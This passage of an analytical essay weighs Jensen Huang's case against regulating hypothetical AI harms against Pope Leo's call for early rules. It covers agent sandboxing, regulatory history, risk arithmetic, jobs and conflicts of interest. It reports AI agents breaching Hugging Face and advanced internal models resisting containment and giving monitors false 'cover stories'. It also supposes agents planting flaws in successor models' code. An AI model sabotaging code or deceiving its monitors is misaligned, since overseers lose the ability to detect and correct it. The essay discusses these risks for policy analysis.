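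Companies that do switch it on may still set the permissions too broadly. The policy prover can verify that an agent's authority stays under a ceiling, but a person has to decide how much authority the job requires. If the bakery's ceiling allowed payments, the prover would approve a rule that let the flour-counting agent empty the bank account. Boitano therefore overstated what the prover does when he told reporters that developers could use OpenShell to prove that an agent had only the authority its job required.

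Choosing the right limit on an agent's privileges is difficult because, as Nvidia's engineers write, agents work out their path as they go and may ask for more privileges. An operator who refuses every request gets little work out of the agent, but if the operator approves every request, the sandbox no longer restricts the agent. Many people will approve too much, as they do when they accept a phone app's terms without reading them.

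Nvidia's launch post lists "shared responsibility" between labs, businesses and hardware makers among the platform's principles. The phrase is common in cloud computing, where the provider is usually responsible for the machines and the customer for the settings. This division is reasonable, but it also means that Nvidia might truthfully say after an incident that its product had worked as configured.

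Even perfect permissions would not prevent the harm an agent can do while obeying them. For example, an agent with permission to answer customers can give them dangerous advice. The supervisor can distinguish read requests from write requests, but it cannot tell whether what the agent writes is true. Sentry's classifiers might catch some harmful messages if they look unusual, but they would probably miss a plausible mistake written in the agent's normal tone.

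This gap matters most at the frontier labs. ABC News describes the fear that AI will become steadily better at training itself, until it can evade the protections people have devised. Agents that help build the next model have permission to write its code. One of them could put a subtle flaw into that code, deliberately or not, without breaking any rule or leaving its sandbox.

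## Should rules wait until harm has happened?

When Huang spoke to Kahn and Nolan of "hypothetical incidents that have not happened", he meant dangers like an agent planting a flaw in its successor's code. He thinks engineers should work on incidents that have happened. Leo wants leaders to consider "what could be down the road" as well. "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen," he said on the plane, ABC News reported.

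### The two arguments, premise by premise

Huang has given his argument only in pieces. A complete version needs four premises.

1. People write bad rules for failures they have never seen.
2. Bad rules are expensive, because they delay benefits and tie engineers to old designs.
3. Technologies become safer as people use them, because each failure shows engineers what to fix.
4. AI's failures will be small enough for people to survive and learn from.

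Britain's early motoring laws are a good example of the first two. In 1865 Parliament required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and limited the vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns. The legislators were thinking of heavy steam engines. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878 but kept the low speed limits until 1896, when French and German firms were already selling petrol cars.

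Huang offers broader support for the second premise. Besides warning the G20 ministers against falling behind, he told them AI is infrastructure, like water, roads and electricity, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*. He credited American regulation and energy policy for Nvidia's plan to invest nearly $1 trillion in the country this year. But water is an awkward example for his argument, because governments test it before anyone falls ill.

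Huang does not state the fourth premise, but his argument needs it. The first three show that people learn well from failures, but that is a reason to wait for a failure only if people can recover from it.

Leo's argument also needs four premises, and he left some of them unspoken on the plane.

1. Nobody can undo certain harms, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.
2. Learning from such a harm comes too late.
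3. AI has a real chance of causing one.
4. People can lower that chance by acting early, at a price worth paying.

The first premise is hardly controversial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. The second premise has a gap, because a small failure can come first and people can learn from it how to prevent the large one. OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot" for this reason. Such a warning is useful only if the next failure resembles it and leaves enough time to respond. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that its models' relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

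Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made Leo's point with a different comparison in a lecture at Oxford in May. According to NDTV, he said the world was as unready for AI as it had been for COVID-19 and other pandemics, and warned that people would "be forced into reactivity". Pandemics had happened before, though, so a government that stockpiled masks in 2015 was not acting on a hypothetical harm in Huang's sense.

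### What made cars safer

Huang's comparison of AI to cars, which Hong reported, depends on the third premise.

Early figures on car deaths support Huang's position. In 1921 about 24 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By 1966 the rate had fallen to between five and six, although the federal government had set almost no safety standards for car design. Better brakes, tyres and roads helped, and so did state laws on licences and traffic. Those laws governed the use of cars, much as Huang would like governments to regulate AI.

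But Americans were driving so much more by 1966 that over 50,000 died on the roads that year. Congress then passed a law letting the federal government set safety standards for new cars. The death rate kept falling and is now a little over one per 100 million miles. Engineering and law both contributed, and historians can't easily separate their effects.

Seat belts show how engineering and regulation worked together. Ford offered belts as an option in the 1950s, and Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, so engineers had solved the problem well before Congress acted. Federal rules required belts in every new American car from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore them. That number rose sharply after states, beginning with New York in 1984, made wearing them compulsory. Nvidia's containment software is now roughly where the seat belt was in 1959,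 a promising invention that companies don't have to include and users don't have to use.

Cars also satisfied Huang's fourth premise. A crash usually killed a few people, and everyone else could study the wreck. Well over a million people had died on American roads by the time Congress acted, but the country survived and could still pass the law. Huang can therefore fairly use the history of cars to argue about AI systems that fail one user at a time, but that history doesn't show whether AI will always fail that way.

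### Technologies regulated before an accident

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. American companies in all three industries need government approval before putting a new product into use.

The law on drugs was itself a response to harm. The medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Since then, regulators have been able to block a drug before it harms people. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, held back the sedative thalidomide because its manufacturer had not given her enough evidence of safety, although she did not yet know that it caused birth defects. Thousands of children in Europe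 and elsewhere were born with damaged limbs before doctors found the cause, while the United States had few cases.

Kelsey's decision is a good answer to Huang's first premise. Congress did not have to foresee birth defects to write a rule that prevented them, because the rule put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A similar law for AI would require the developer to show, before training or release, that it could contain an agent, without describing how the agent might escape. But AI developers may lack the reasonably good safety tests that drug companies had.

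Nuclear reactors are a better example for Huang. Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954, before any existed, though legislators had seen what atomic bombs could do. Safety rules later made plants slower and more expensive to build, although how much of the cost came from regulation is disputed. Where utilities burned coal instead, the polluted air killed people. Caution contributed to those deaths, but they rarely appear in accident reports.

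Regulating genetic engineering went more smoothly. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the US government issued guidelines for the research it funded, all before any accident had happened. As the experiments proved safer than expected, the government relaxed the guidelines, and the biotechnology industry grew. Speculative rules do not have to stop a technology from developing if officials are willing to loosen them. But the biologists had agreed among themselves and had little money at stake, which is not true of the frontier labs.

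### What a slowdown would have to achieve

Suppose, with invented figures, that a slowdown would reduce the world's welfare by 1 unit and a catastrophe would reduce it by 1,000. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent would save an expected 1 unit (0.1 per cent of 1,000), so the slowdown is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. In general, the cut in risk must be larger than the loss from the slowdown divided by the loss from the catastrophe.

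The table shows how much of the existing risk a slowdown must remove to be worthwhile, with the catastrophe held at 1,000 and the other figures varied.

| Risk without a slowdown | If the slowdown costs 1 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| 0.05% | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| 1% | more than a tenth | breaks even at best | never pays |
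| 10% | more than a hundredth | more than a tenth | more than half |

Huang's "0% chance" puts him in the top row, at least until 2030, the year it covers. On that estimate, a slowdown would remove no risk, so any drawback is enough reason to reject it. At Hubinger's 10 per cent, a slowdown could be worthwhile even if it had large drawbacks. Most of the dispute depends on this number, but Huang could accept 10 per cent and still oppose a slowdown if he thought researchers would learn nothing from the extra time, because then it would remove no risk.

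The ratio of 1 to 1,000 is arbitrary, but a rough count of lives gives something close to it. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is also an invented figure, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, roughly 1,300 times as many. For a one-year delay to be worthwhile, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly 0.08 percentage points. That is a small reduction, even with the lives lost to delay counted. The calculation leaves out AI's other benefits, which would raise the required reduction, and future generations, which would lower it.

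The arithmetic can also justify too much caution. If someone counts the loss of all future generations as a trillion units, a slowdown that does 1 unit of harm is worthwhile even if it removes a risk of only one in a hundred billion. Anyone could then justify halting any technology by imagining a large enough disaster. Huang's complaint about "theoretical harm" is most reasonable here, and the remedy is to ask for evidence that the risk is more than imaginary.

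The model also assumes that everyone slows down together. If only the careful labs do, a careless rival may take the lead. If that raises the risk from 10 to 11 per cent, the slowdown loses 1 unit and adds an expected loss of 10. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

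Anthropic's conduct fits that description. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. The critic Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is evidence against relying on voluntary slowdowns and some evidence for a law that binds every company in a country, though it would not bind rivals abroad.

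One omitted point in Leo's favour is that a government can slow AI and lift the restriction later if it finds little danger, as American officials did with genetic engineering. If it waits and turns out to be wrong, it may be unable to correct the mistake.

### Estimates of the risk

Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within ten years is the personal judgement of someone who studies the problem professionally. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his main reason, which is that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI much smarter than any human). Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he considered the risk from existing models "low", so his estimate is almost entirely about systems that nobody has built yet.

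Other well-known estimates are similar in size but don't all measure the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20. Amodei's 25 per cent was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which might include disasters that most people survive. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, gave a conditional forecast instead. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." Huang could agree with that and reply that nobody will build such a system soon.

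Axios adds that people inside a lab can use "10 per cent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. So these figures are better evidence that informed people can't rule out a catastrophe than that its probability is 10 per cent instead of 3 or 30.

Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," and according to Fortune (2026) he was writing in a personal capacity. Senior employees may worry more because they have more information. But Anthropic's founders already feared AI and hired others who did, so the pattern could instead reflect who joined early.

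Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents that could take over the internet is easier to test, because he gave a timeframe of six to twelve months. Observers should be able to say by September 2027 whether AI has that capability.

Surveys that reach beyond the labs show that the worry is not confined to Anthropic. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, and the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI leads to extinction or something similarly severe. In a survey of 111 experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. People who build AI have not necessarily studied how it might escape control. Both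 surveys predate the advances of 2026.

Sceptics make two objections to the forecasts. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. He was wrong, which is a reason to discount confident dates, but one failed forecast is little evidence about the danger itself. In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a deeper objection, that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. They prefer measures that make society more resilient whichever forecast is right.

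Their objection means that Hubinger's number can't be treated as an actuarial estimate, but it doesn't settle what a government should do when serious estimates of the risk range from nearly zero to more than 10 per cent. With the figures in the table, a cheap slowdown that removed a fifth of the risk would be worthwhile at any estimate above 0.5 per cent.

### Present models and unreleased ones

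Assessments of particular models provide firmer evidence than general estimates, but only about the models they cover. Anthropic's August report covered February to July 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

METR examined that judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

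This is an outside expert opinion based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not meaningfully independent, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties might make METR too kind to Anthropic, but they are less of a reason to doubt the criticisms it published.

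Huang can fairly cite the review about today's models, but its reasoning weakens his position as models improve. Limited capability protects people only until developers build more capable models, and Huang wants them to do that quickly.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

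Mills's article relies on anonymous sources, who may know more than any outside reviewer, but readers can't check who they are or how many of their colleagues disagree. The companies did not dismiss the problem in their replies. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

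The article also describes a practical problem with waiting for harm. Researchers used to monitor models by reading the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or produced a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, a harmful act might go unnoticed for months, and a regulator waiting for a confirmed incident could start much later than planned.

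Legislators could pass a rule now that takes effect when a test finds a dangerous capability. Huang's advice to companies is similar in that it applies before anyone has been hurt. Dina reported that he advised them to pause or pace their work if they feel out of control.

Anthropic already sets such thresholds for itself, including one for models that can automate AI research. In November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, drawing on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report, and no law prevents it from doing so again.

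## Do the pope and Huang want the same thing?

Kahn reported that Huang's "same thing" was "an optimistic future where this technology has great positive impact in society", reached with responsibility, safety and accountability. People can agree on an aim that broad and still disagree about what would count as reaching it, or about how to get there. Suppose two parents both want their son to do well at school. If they disagree only about hiring a tutor, his marks over the next year may settle the argument. If one thinks doing well means top marks and the other thinks it means enjoying his lessons, better information about tutors won't help much.

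The pope and Huang disagree about what counts as success when it comes to work. That disagreement would be harder to narrow than one about means, where looking at evidence would probably help.

### Jobs and the dignity of work

Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years. Huang replied in July of that year, "There will be more jobs" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario*, 2025). He expected mass unemployment only if "the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*, 2025). A year later he conceded that everybody's job would change but still called AI a net creator of jobs (webindia123, *AI job disruption inevitable, but tech will be net job creator*, 2026).

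Huang argues that AI may take over some of a job's tasks, but people still have to serve its purpose. A job "has a purpose, and that purpose has many tasks", he said in remarks reported by Fortune (2026). His favourite example is the radiologist. 华尔街见闻's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火* (2026) reports that he told Ezra Klein in a September interview that AI let radiologists handle more cases, which raised hospitals' income and their demand for radiologists.

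This works where customers want more of a service once it becomes faster or cheaper. Hospitals, for example, have patients waiting for scans. But a company with 500 employees needs only 500 payslips a month, so it needs fewer clerks when they work faster.

Some of the gloomier forecasters have moved closer to Huang's view. Amodei now says automation may expand people's responsibilities, and Altman said in May that AI would not cause a "jobs apocalypse". But the same Fortune article cites an estimate that AI could displace about 15 million people over the next decade. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*, Fore (2026) reports that Huang has predicted "hundreds of thousands" of new jobs, including work for people who like to "make things with their hands". Those would replace only a small part of 15 million jobs, so he presumably expects many more elsewhere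 in the economy.

Leo does not dispute the total. He wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas* that a company's wish to earn more does not excuse decisions that "systematically sacrifice jobs", since people are "an end, not a means" (quoted in Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026, *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death,’*).

Suppose an insurer replaces 1,000 claims clerks with AI to raise its profits, and a data centre in another state hires 1,200 electricians. By Huang's measure, AI has created a net 200 jobs. Leo would want to know what happened to the clerks and whether the insurer had any better reason than profit. If the clerks were simply abandoned, the electricians' jobs wouldn't answer his objection, however many there were. He isn't asking employers to keep every job, since the word "systematically" leaves room for a failing firm to cut staff.

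Huang and Leo also differ on who should do the adjusting. In June, Huang said, "I would advocate that everybody use AI. Just go engage it," and called for "new social norms" (Fortune, 2026). Using AI is sensible advice for workers whose employers are keeping them on. Leo addresses employers and legislators, who decide whether workers keep their jobs and what help they get if they lose them.

### Wealth, power and open-weight models

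The two men come closest to agreeing about the risk of depending on others for AI. Leo warned in August that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" and widen the gap between rich and poor (Gioino, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, 2026). Eight days later, Huang told the G20 meeting in North Carolina that every country and company should invest in building its own intelligence. "You can't outsource all of your intelligence to somebody else," he said (Prokerala, *AI will not wipe out jobs*, 2026).

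Huang's remedy is open-weight models. According to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), he compared closed models to bottled water and open ones to free water at the All-In conference on 14 September. He said that 80 per cent of AI start-ups used open models, and that he wanted every American company and student to be able to take part. He made a related point in 2025, saying that AI was already levelling the field for people who know less about technology.

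Open weights address part of Leo's complaint. He wrote that "a more moral AI is not enough" if a few people determine its morality. Anyone with the skill and the hardware can retrain an open model to follow different values, and its maker cannot later raise the price or withdraw it. On this point Huang is closer to the pope than Anthropic, which does not release its models' weights.

But open models still run on computers that somebody has to own. Huang said a data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to build and can earn $40 billion to $50 billion a year in rent, 华尔街见闻 reports. A student can download a model for free, but only a very large company or a rich state can own a data centre of that size. Open models therefore weaken the firms that sell access to models and strengthen those that own or supply data centres, above all Nvidia.

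Open weights also don't determine who gets the income from AI. At the Vatican in May, Christopher Olah of Anthropic asked how the gains of AI could reach countries that do not develop it. "We do not have a mechanism for this," he said, as quoted in PBS News Hour's *Pope Leo calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). Huang could fairly offer open models as part of such a mechanism. Leo would still want law and independent oversight, and a regulator can't recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

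### Military use

Leo wrote that it is "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems. According to The Catholic Weekly, he said in May that he had been influenced by his talks with industry leaders, including "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human control.

Huang appears to have no clear public position on whether a machine may decide to kill. The closest remark in the coverage of his autumn interviews is a promise to Klein, paraphrased by 华尔街见闻, that Nvidia would not supply computing power for systems that no human had helped evaluate. That promise concerns testing, so engineers could keep to it by evaluating a weapon thoroughly and then letting it choose its own targets, which Leo forbids.

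Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, answered the pope by saying "We're all for peace" but arguing that Europe needs military AI because its adversaries use it, RTÉ reported. Nvidia is a partner and major backer of Mistral, but it may not share Mensch's opinions. His argument is also compatible with Leo's rule, because an army could use AI to find mines or plan its supplies while its officers made every decision to kill.

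Huang has not answered the question about war, which takes up much of the encyclical, so he can't claim to agree with the pope on it. But assuming that he disagrees would also be unfair.

### Who should decide the pace

On the plane, Leo wanted politicians, AI leaders and social organisations "to come together and look at what is happening already", according to Winfield's AP report in the Chicago Sun-Times. That would give people outside the industry a say in how fast it moves.

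Huang leaves the decision mainly to the companies, but he holds them to a stricter standard than his slogans suggest. Dina (2026) reported in *'Don't ship the product'* that he told Klein labs should not release models they cannot control, and that he backed auditors. In 虎嗅网's account of the same interview, he said that a lab that cannot control its AI must close. At the All-In conference, he had suggested outside assessments modelled on financial audits, two weeks before he signed the White House accord that promised them. He also told Klein that he was not against regulation as such, according to 华尔街见闻. It is unclear from these reports whether he would make the audits compulsory.

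Huang also said that Nvidia puts 80 per cent of its research and development into verification, meaning checks that a design works as intended. He thought AI labs put roughly 80 per cent into making models more capable and 20 per cent into evaluating their safety, and he wanted them to gradually reverse that ratio.

For a lab with a fixed budget, that would cut capability work from 80 to 20 per cent of spending, and models would almost certainly improve more slowly. To keep spending the same amount on capability work, the lab would have to quadruple its total budget. Huang may expect budgets to grow that much, but if he doesn't, he has in effect recommended a slowdown without calling it one.

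### Two readings of the sentence

On a generous reading, Huang said "we all care about the same thing" to open a conversation. People who believe they share an aim find it easier to bargain over the rest, and he and Leo have things to bargain over. Both support some form of outside scrutiny of AI companies and want poorer countries to depend less on foreign technology. Huang also told Klein that AI safety requires the United States and China to cooperate, because unsafe systems on either side would harm everyone. When a journalist asked Leo about those two countries, he called for talks. Kahn and Nolan describe Huang as claiming common ground with "some" of the pope's concerns, which is narrower than the claim in the headline.

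On a critical reading, Huang turned a dispute about regulation into apparent agreement. Leo had said that Huang opposed limits and government rules. If everyone already wants the same thing, that objection looks like a misunderstanding, and nobody has to explain why the rules are unnecessary. Both men also use the word "accountability," which adds to the impression of agreement. Leo uses it to include legal frameworks and overseers outside the company, while Huang told CBS that companies should answer to existing laws before anyone writes new ones.

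One sentence in an edited interview is not enough to judge Huang's intention. He may sincerely want common ground and also be glad to stop talking about regulation. A fair test is whether he and Leo could draft a page of commitments together. They could probably agree on outside audits, but they would disagree about whether a government could order a company to stop after a bad audit.

The word "all" is also hard to reconcile with Huang's accusation in September that some AI leaders were frightening the public for ulterior reasons, because it implies that those leaders care about the same thing as everyone else.

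### Huang's accusations against AI leaders

Huang has offered several explanations for the warnings. In May, when he still thought they were meant to help, he partly blamed chief executives who assume they know everything (Fortune, 2026). In July he told Axios that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage". At a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September he said the industry was about to launch cybersecurity products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, as Bomey reported.

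Ten days later, Huang said on CBS that the labs were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", according to Hong. In the same interview he admitted, "I don't know what their motives are", so he was guessing when he said that they "must" have ulterior reasons.

The charge about laws deserves the most attention. Huang told Klein that he had never before heard a chief executive ask for exemptions from antitrust and product-liability law to control the company's own pace. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because cartels use such agreements to raise prices. Labs that agreed to slow down together could break it, so they might need an exemption even if they were sincere. A cartel would need one too, so the request is little evidence of motive. Relief from product liability is harder to defend. A company can develop AI more slowly and still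 pay for the harm its products do, so if a lab did ask for that exemption, Huang has good reason to be suspicious.

The cybersecurity theory could apply to a company with a security product to sell, but it explains much less about individuals who don't need to frighten anyone to sell software. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before he published his warning, in which he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

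Fear may not even benefit the labs. A warning can make a company's models sound powerful, which may attract customers. But it can also bring regulation or scare off investors just as the company wants to sell stock. Winfield and colleagues reported in May that OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading towards public offerings at valuations near a trillion dollars.

On the plane, Leo rejected the idea that people spread the warnings for "financial" or other benefit. He gave no more evidence that the experts were sincere than Huang gave that they were acting in bad faith. But Leo needed it less, because a warning can deserve serious attention even when the person giving it stands to gain.

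### Nvidia's interest

Huang himself has a larger financial stake than most of the people he accuses. Nvidia had revenue of about $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, most of it from data-centre products, and by August it was the most valuable company in the world. As Bomey noted, Nvidia can sell more chips if AI grows faster and faces fewer restrictions.

Nvidia also invests in its customers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in February 2026 it put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round. In October Huang said Nvidia would announce another $2 billion of investment in Europe, on top of the $8 billion it had already committed there, Nolan reported.

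Critics call some of these investments circular because the customer can spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Huang replied at the Goldman Sachs conference, to laughter, that "we put in one, and a hundred comes back in." If the ratio were anywhere near that, most of the customers' spending would come from other sources, and the sales would be real. But Huang would then have even more reason to want those customers to keep building, since Nvidia would earn from both their purchases and its shares in them.

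Safety is now part of Nvidia's business too, since Sentry runs on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia announced its safety platform eighteen days after Huang suggested that other companies were stirring up fear to sell security products. By his reasoning, people could suspect Nvidia of the same thing. That would be unfair without more evidence, because the breach of Hugging Face gave engineers a good reason to build such a product. But Huang didn't give other companies the same benefit of the doubt.

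### The Vatican's ties to Anthropic

The pope's connection to Anthropic also needs checking. Leo opened his remarks at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* by thanking Olah, "almost as if he were a head of state", in the words of The Star's *To understand Pope Leo’s efforts on AI, look at the man* (2026). Some critics saw Olah's inclusion as papal approval of Anthropic. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared it instead to a papal audience with a head of state, which does not imply endorsement.

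The Vatican had its own reasons for choosing Anthropic. The Vatican's talks with Silicon Valley had included other companies, according to the USCCB. But Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about Leo, told PBS News Hour that Anthropic had cooperated with the Vatican more than any competitor had. He also said, citing his own sources, that Leo thought the company was courageous for refusing to give the American military unrestricted use of its technology. The Trump administration responded to the refusal by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic sued.

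The coverage of the launch describes no payment or investment between Anthropic and the Vatican. Anthropic gained standing, which is valuable to a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals. The Vatican gained access to people who build frontier models. The danger for Leo is that he may have heard more from worried developers than from confident ones like Huang. Outsiders can't easily find out, because Vatican officials declined to say who had contributed to the encyclical.

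In his text, however, Leo repeatedly attacks the concentration of power and data in a few private hands, including those of his guest's company, Anthropic. Olah welcomed the criticism and asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", which amounts to admitting that incentives can sway a company like his.

### What an interest shows

A speaker's interest in a claim makes his statement less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip seller has a 95 per cent chance of calling AI controllable if it is and a 90 per cent chance if it isn't. A listener who started at 50 per cent should move only to about 51 per cent on hearing him, because he would probably have said so either way. But his saying so doesn't make the claim more likely to be false.

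Now suppose an employee would resign and issue a public warning with a probability of 30 per cent if the danger is real and 3 per cent if it isn't. The same listener should raise their estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 50 to about 91 per cent. Resigning costs the employee a salary, so few people would do it without believing the warning. But sincere people can be wrong. If the employee would be almost as likely to believe in the danger when it did not exist, the two probabilities would be much closer, and the resignation should raise the listener's estimate far less.

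These calculations concern how far to trust someone's word, which matters less when a listener can inspect the evidence directly. The agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not anyone profits from talking about it, and METR and Redwood Research were able to investigate how. An independent laboratory could likewise test whether Nvidia's platform keeps equally capable agents contained. If it does, the result would be good evidence for Huang's claim, even if it helped Nvidia sell more chips.
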